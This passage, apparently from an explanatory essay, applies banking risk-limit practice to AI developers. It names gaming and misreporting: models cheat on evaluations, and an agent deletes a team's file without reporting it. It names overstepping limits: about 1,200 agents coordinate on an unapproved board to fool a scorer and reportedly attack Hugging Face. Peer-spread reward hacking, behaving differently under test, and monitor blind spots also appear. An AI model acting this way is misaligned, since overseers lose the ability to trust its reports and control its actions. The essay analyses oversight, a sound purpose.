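The indicators have also become outdated quickly. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best model solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two tests. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench from their work because models were solving about 93% of its tasks. A developer that tied a limit to Cybench would have had to replace the test within a year and put all the questions to the experts again.

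### Rough numbers in limits

SaferAI's best argument for using the numbers anyway is the history of nuclear power. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the industry's first risk estimates were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods, which others could then criticise and improve.

Rough estimates are also enough to answer some questions. Anterola and colleagues calculate how much a developer would have to restrict a model like Mythos Preview to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. The answer depends on the current cost of cybercrime, because the harm they estimate rises in proportion to it.

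| Assumed yearly cost of cybercrime | Exposure allowed, compared with public access |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | about 7.5% |
| $500 billion | about 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | about 0.75% |

Unrestricted public access far exceeds the limit in every row. Whether a programme for vetted customers is strict enough depends on which row is right and on the calculation's other rough inputs. The calculation therefore supports a decision against opening such an AI model to everyone without safeguards, but a developer can't use it to decide how many customers to vet.

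The case against rough numbers is that people forget they are rough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when managers use it to compare different dangers or allocate resources, as they would in a limit hierarchy. A team that wants to release a model also has an interest in a low estimate. If it halved each of the four parts in SaferAI's formula, perhaps while staying within the range of expert opinion, it would cut the estimated damage by 94%, whereas JPMorgan's spreadsheet cut the bank's measured risk by half.

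JPMorgan's losses exposed its mistake within months. A developer that estimated its annual risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 100 would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and would probably grow more confident during that time.

A sensible compromise is to let risk estimates block a release but not justify one on their own. If even the optimistic end of the range exceeds what the board will accept, the developer doesn't release the model. If the pessimistic end is comfortably below the limit, that counts in favour of release, but the developer still has to meet its other requirements. This approach uses the estimates where they are most robust and gives staff less to gain from understating the risk. It doesn't allow a manager to transfer a risk allowance of 5 in a million from one team to another, because no current estimate is nearly that precise.

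### Limits that need no probability of catastrophe

The EU's code already allows developers to express risk as a qualitative score or a matrix instead of a probability. Some useful limits don't require even that, because staff can check them by counting events.

| Limit | What staff count | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access during frontier training | Any access at all | The risk while everyone obeys |
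| Stricter safeguards once a model completes a simulated network attack | Completions in a fixed number of attempts | How much harm a completion implies |
| A pause after a set number of escapes in three months | Confirmed escapes | How many escapes nobody noticed |
| A maximum for customers' losses from agents' everyday mistakes | Money lost | The risk of catastrophe |

Anterola and colleagues propose a version of the second limit and stress that it would stand even if their dollar figures were wrong. Developers would have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand, because a company that could choose either after seeing the results could avoid the trigger. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a model given more computing power gets further.

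A developer could use a bank's methods nearly unchanged only for the last limit in the table. Agents presumably make mistakes such as deleting files or paying the wrong supplier often enough to leave a record, and the damage can be measured in money. A developer could estimate the frequency and severity of these losses, give each product team a share of the total, and find out within months whether its estimates were accurate.

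## What tests and monitoring offer in place of daily market prices

A limit only works if someone knows how much of it is in use. Banks find out every day because markets reprice most of what they hold. AI developers have no such prices and, as Mehta pointed out, no trading partners who keep reassessing their risk, so they have to rely on testing their models' capabilities and monitoring what the models are doing.

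### How a trading desk sees its use of a limit

Suppose the bond desk with a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of €30 million ends Monday with a VaR of €24 million, 80% of its limit. On Tuesday the bond market falls sharply. That evening, staff revalue every position at the closing prices, record the loss, and recalculate VaR with the day's price changes. If VaR is now €28 million, the head of the desk knows by Wednesday morning that only €2 million of the limit is left.

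Market prices come from people outside the bank. The desk's report values a bond at the price other people are paying, even if a trader is sure it is worth more.

The daily results also let the bank backtest its VaR model, as Deutsche Bank does, by counting the days when losses exceed VaR. A correct 99% model should produce about 2.5 of these exceptions in 250 trading days. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank with more than four exceptions has to multiply its measured risk by a larger number when it calculates its capital requirement.

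| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Even this check is fairly weak over a single year. A correct model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance. If losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should, the model still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. But the bank gets another 250 results the next year, so a bad model seldom stays in the green zone for long.

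### Assets that nobody trades

Banks also hold assets without a market price, such as loans to private companies and derivatives written for a single client. These are a closer comparison for AI risk, because bank staff have to value them with a model.

Take a loan that will pay €100 million in five years. Its value today depends on the yearly return that a buyer would demand for the risk:

at 8%: 100 ÷ 1.08⁵ ≈ €68 million

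at 10%: 100 ÷ 1.10⁵ ≈ €62 million

If nobody has sold a similar loan recently, both rates may be defensible, and a trader with a bonus at stake will prefer 8%. The Basel Committee therefore lets dealers value positions daily but requires a unit independent of the dealing room to verify prices and model inputs at least monthly. It also expects banks to be more conservative when they use a model to value something.

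These checks can fail. In early 2012, the traders behind JPMorgan's losses stopped valuing their credit derivatives near the midpoint of the prices that dealers were quoting. They chose prices elsewhere in the quoted range that made the losses look smaller, and the bank's price checkers mostly accepted those prices because they were within the range. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter net income by $459 million.

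An AI developer's tests have the same weakness as a bank's valuation of a loan, since the developer chooses the method and has an interest in the result. The bank will eventually find out whether its valuation was reasonable, because the loan will be repaid or not, but the developer may never find out how good its estimate of catastrophic risk was.

### How far abilities move between tests

Developers' safety frameworks mostly call for new assessments every few months or when a model changes. Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies should update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties testing to new models and significant changes rather than to fixed intervals. In its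 first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning.

Six months is a long time in AI. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, had a best score of about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Spread evenly over the 14 months, the rise is

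(97.6 − 5) ÷ 14 ≈ 6.6 percentage points a month

or about 40 points in six months. Skill at mathematics isn't dangerous in itself, but suppose hacking ability rose as quickly on a test where the developer wanted to act before a model reached 50%. With tests every six months, it would have to act at around 10%. With monthly tests it could wait until about 43%. Since abilities tend to jump when a new model arrives, the real margins would have to be wider.

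The FrontierMath scores belong to different models, and a released model's weights don't change. The interval between tests matters more for a model in training, because it keeps changing and staff may already be using it. A developer can run cheap automated tests on every saved version, but it can't gather a team of virologists each time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that the pace of development and rapidly rising computing costs were putting pressure on testers, while abilities were becoming harder to measure.

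### When a score is misleading

After the 97.6% result, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that models solve too many of its problems for the tier to distinguish one model from another. A model much better at mathematics than Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher. A bank would have the same problem if its risk report showed €30 million whether the desk's VaR was €30 million or €300 million.

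Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the new test may soon be saturated too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI called it its hardest such challenge to date. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models had already solved it. AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do.

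A low score can also understate a model's ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the abilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting and connected tools. Scores also depend on how long a test runs. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser in OpenAI's laboratory, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

Cheating inflates scores. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the task or its environment, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit loopholes that earn a high reward, according to evaluation guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

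How testers handle these cases can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of the 60:

- 60% if the testers count cheating as success
- 40% if they count it as failure
- 50% if they leave out the 20 tasks

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, and found that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A developer with a limit of 45% on such a test would therefore need to decide beforehand how to detect and score cheating.

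Testers can't correct test scores for cheating by subtracting a standard amount, because an amount that is right for one model could be badly wrong for its successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR task set on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, far more than most models do on most tests. According to CyberScoop, AISI also found that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible.

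Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about behaviour in use.

### From a score to a laboratory bench

Even an accurate score doesn't show how much a model would help someone do harm. The best way to find out is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups manage to do.

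*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large trial. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
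|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages in the first row represent only four and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated from pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

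These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which scored well on written biology tests but didn't give novices the skills of a virologist. They don't rule out a serious effect, though, because so few people finished the whole sequence that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The results also don't show how much the models would help trained biologists, who might get more out of the same advice.

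An uplift trial measures something much closer to harm than a quiz does, but it is slow. By the time one trial's results came out in February 2026, developers had replaced the models it tested. A developer couldn't run a trial every time it updated a model, but it could use trials to check whether its quick tests predict real performance, much as a bank checks a valuation model against the sale price whenever one of its rarely traded loans sells.

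### What monitoring can count

Monitoring produces daily figures. On its own computers, a developer can count running agents, internet connections, blocked requests and suspended accounts. It can also record how much of the agents' work its monitors cover, but not how much misuse they miss.

Imagine a million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor flags 90% of the malicious sessions and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the others:

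real alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Staff would have about 1,090 alerts to examine, of which only one in twelve would be real, and they would have no record of the ten malicious sessions that the monitor missed. If alerts fell by half the next day, attackers might have given up or found a way around the monitor. A falling VaR can also be misleading, but the bank still sees every loss.

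OpenAI's summer accident shows how much can go unnoticed. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool a test's automatic scorer (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had carried it out.

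A developer can estimate how many attacks its monitor misses by secretly planting some. If testers plant 200 attacks and the monitor catches 180, its catch rate is 90%. If staff also confirm 45 real attacks in the same period, the estimated total is 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50, so about five got through. This is the closest equivalent to a daily backtest that a developer could run now. The estimate is reliable only if real attackers resemble the testers. If the monitor catches only half of the real attacks, it missed 45 rather than five, and the results from the planted attacks would not reveal the error.

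No method of this kind covers models that people run on their own computers. Some business customers also have agreements that stop the developer from keeping their data, so staff can't search past data for an attack they have only just learned to recognise.

### A cheating rate for every model

Market prices let a bank compare very different assets on one scale. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers something a little like this for AI by publishing the results of the same safety tests on many models. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

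| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers don't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

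The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. The range around Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Sol's or Neon's.

The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first might be safe to use for most jobs, while the second could cheat on any of them. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would do, since skipping a software check and disabling a security system could each count as one run with cheating.

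A rate for one agent may not hold for a group, either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat:

- 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.
- 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.
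- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A developer that uses a cheating rate of 0.8% to estimate the total across its company might expect 8 cheats from 1,000 agents. But if the agents can read each other's work, the first cheat could lead to hundreds, and the estimate would be far too low. The developer would therefore need to test groups of agents under the conditions in which it uses them.

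### Outside assessors as price checkers

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and he compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators' work would also resemble a bank's independent price checks, since they would examine the developer's own risk estimates.

Anthropic has gone further with this than OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

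OpenAI chose narrower projects with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of two of these projects in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
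| Scope | The company's risks, including how much AI speeds up its research | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact | Transluce publishes; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

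Redactions limited what readers could check in METR's first results from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep this information from competitors. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR itself thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

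METR may now disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This is an improvement on METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger limitation at OpenAI, because a developer's newest models are often internal and staff may use them for months before release. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public wouldn't see them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

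Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that, and researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to bring in credible outsiders. In one project that could be particularly useful, METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, the kind of error a bank finds by backtesting.

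Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, arguing that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges is right about the authority, because a supervisor can order a bank to act and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor.

METR is more independent of the companies it assesses than a bank's price checkers, who are the bank's own employees. But price checkers have a regular routine, and their corrections can change the value of a position in the bank's accounts. No assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI has the power to change a model's risk rating. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. That would give assessors a routine, and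 a developer could give them authority over risk ratings by agreeing that its assessor's rating applies until the board overrules it in writing.

How evaluators are funded is another concern. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

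### Limits that a developer could check daily

Some quantities already change hands fast enough inside a developer's systems to support a daily limit, while others take months to measure.

| Quantity | How often a developer could update it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connections from frontier training | Continuously | Connections by routes that nobody logs |
| Agents acting without human approval | Continuously | How much damage each could do |
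| Share of agents' work that monitors cover | Daily | What the monitors fail to notice |
| Share of planted attacks caught | Daily, if testers keep planting them | New kinds of attack |
| Score on an automated hacking test | With each saved version of a model | Saturation, cheating and weak prompting |
| Help given to novices in a laboratory | After months | Later models |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Whenever experts revise their estimates | Any check against outcomes |

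A limit on the number of agents acting without approval could work much like a trading limit. Suppose a developer allows 10,000 at once and gives 6,000 to research, 3,000 to engineering and 1,000 to security. If research is running 5,400, it has used 90% of its share, and the head of research can see this at any moment. Engineering could lend research 500 of its share and the total would still be 10,000, without anyone having to estimate how the two teams' risks are correlated.

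The developer would need separate limits for different permissions, because an agent that books meeting rooms shouldn't count the same as one that can change the company's monitoring software. It might allow 10,000 agents that can only read files, 500 that can change shared code and none that can alter their own monitors without approval. Every team could check its use of these limits daily, but choosing 500 instead of 50 would still be a judgement about risk that can't be tested by counting agents.
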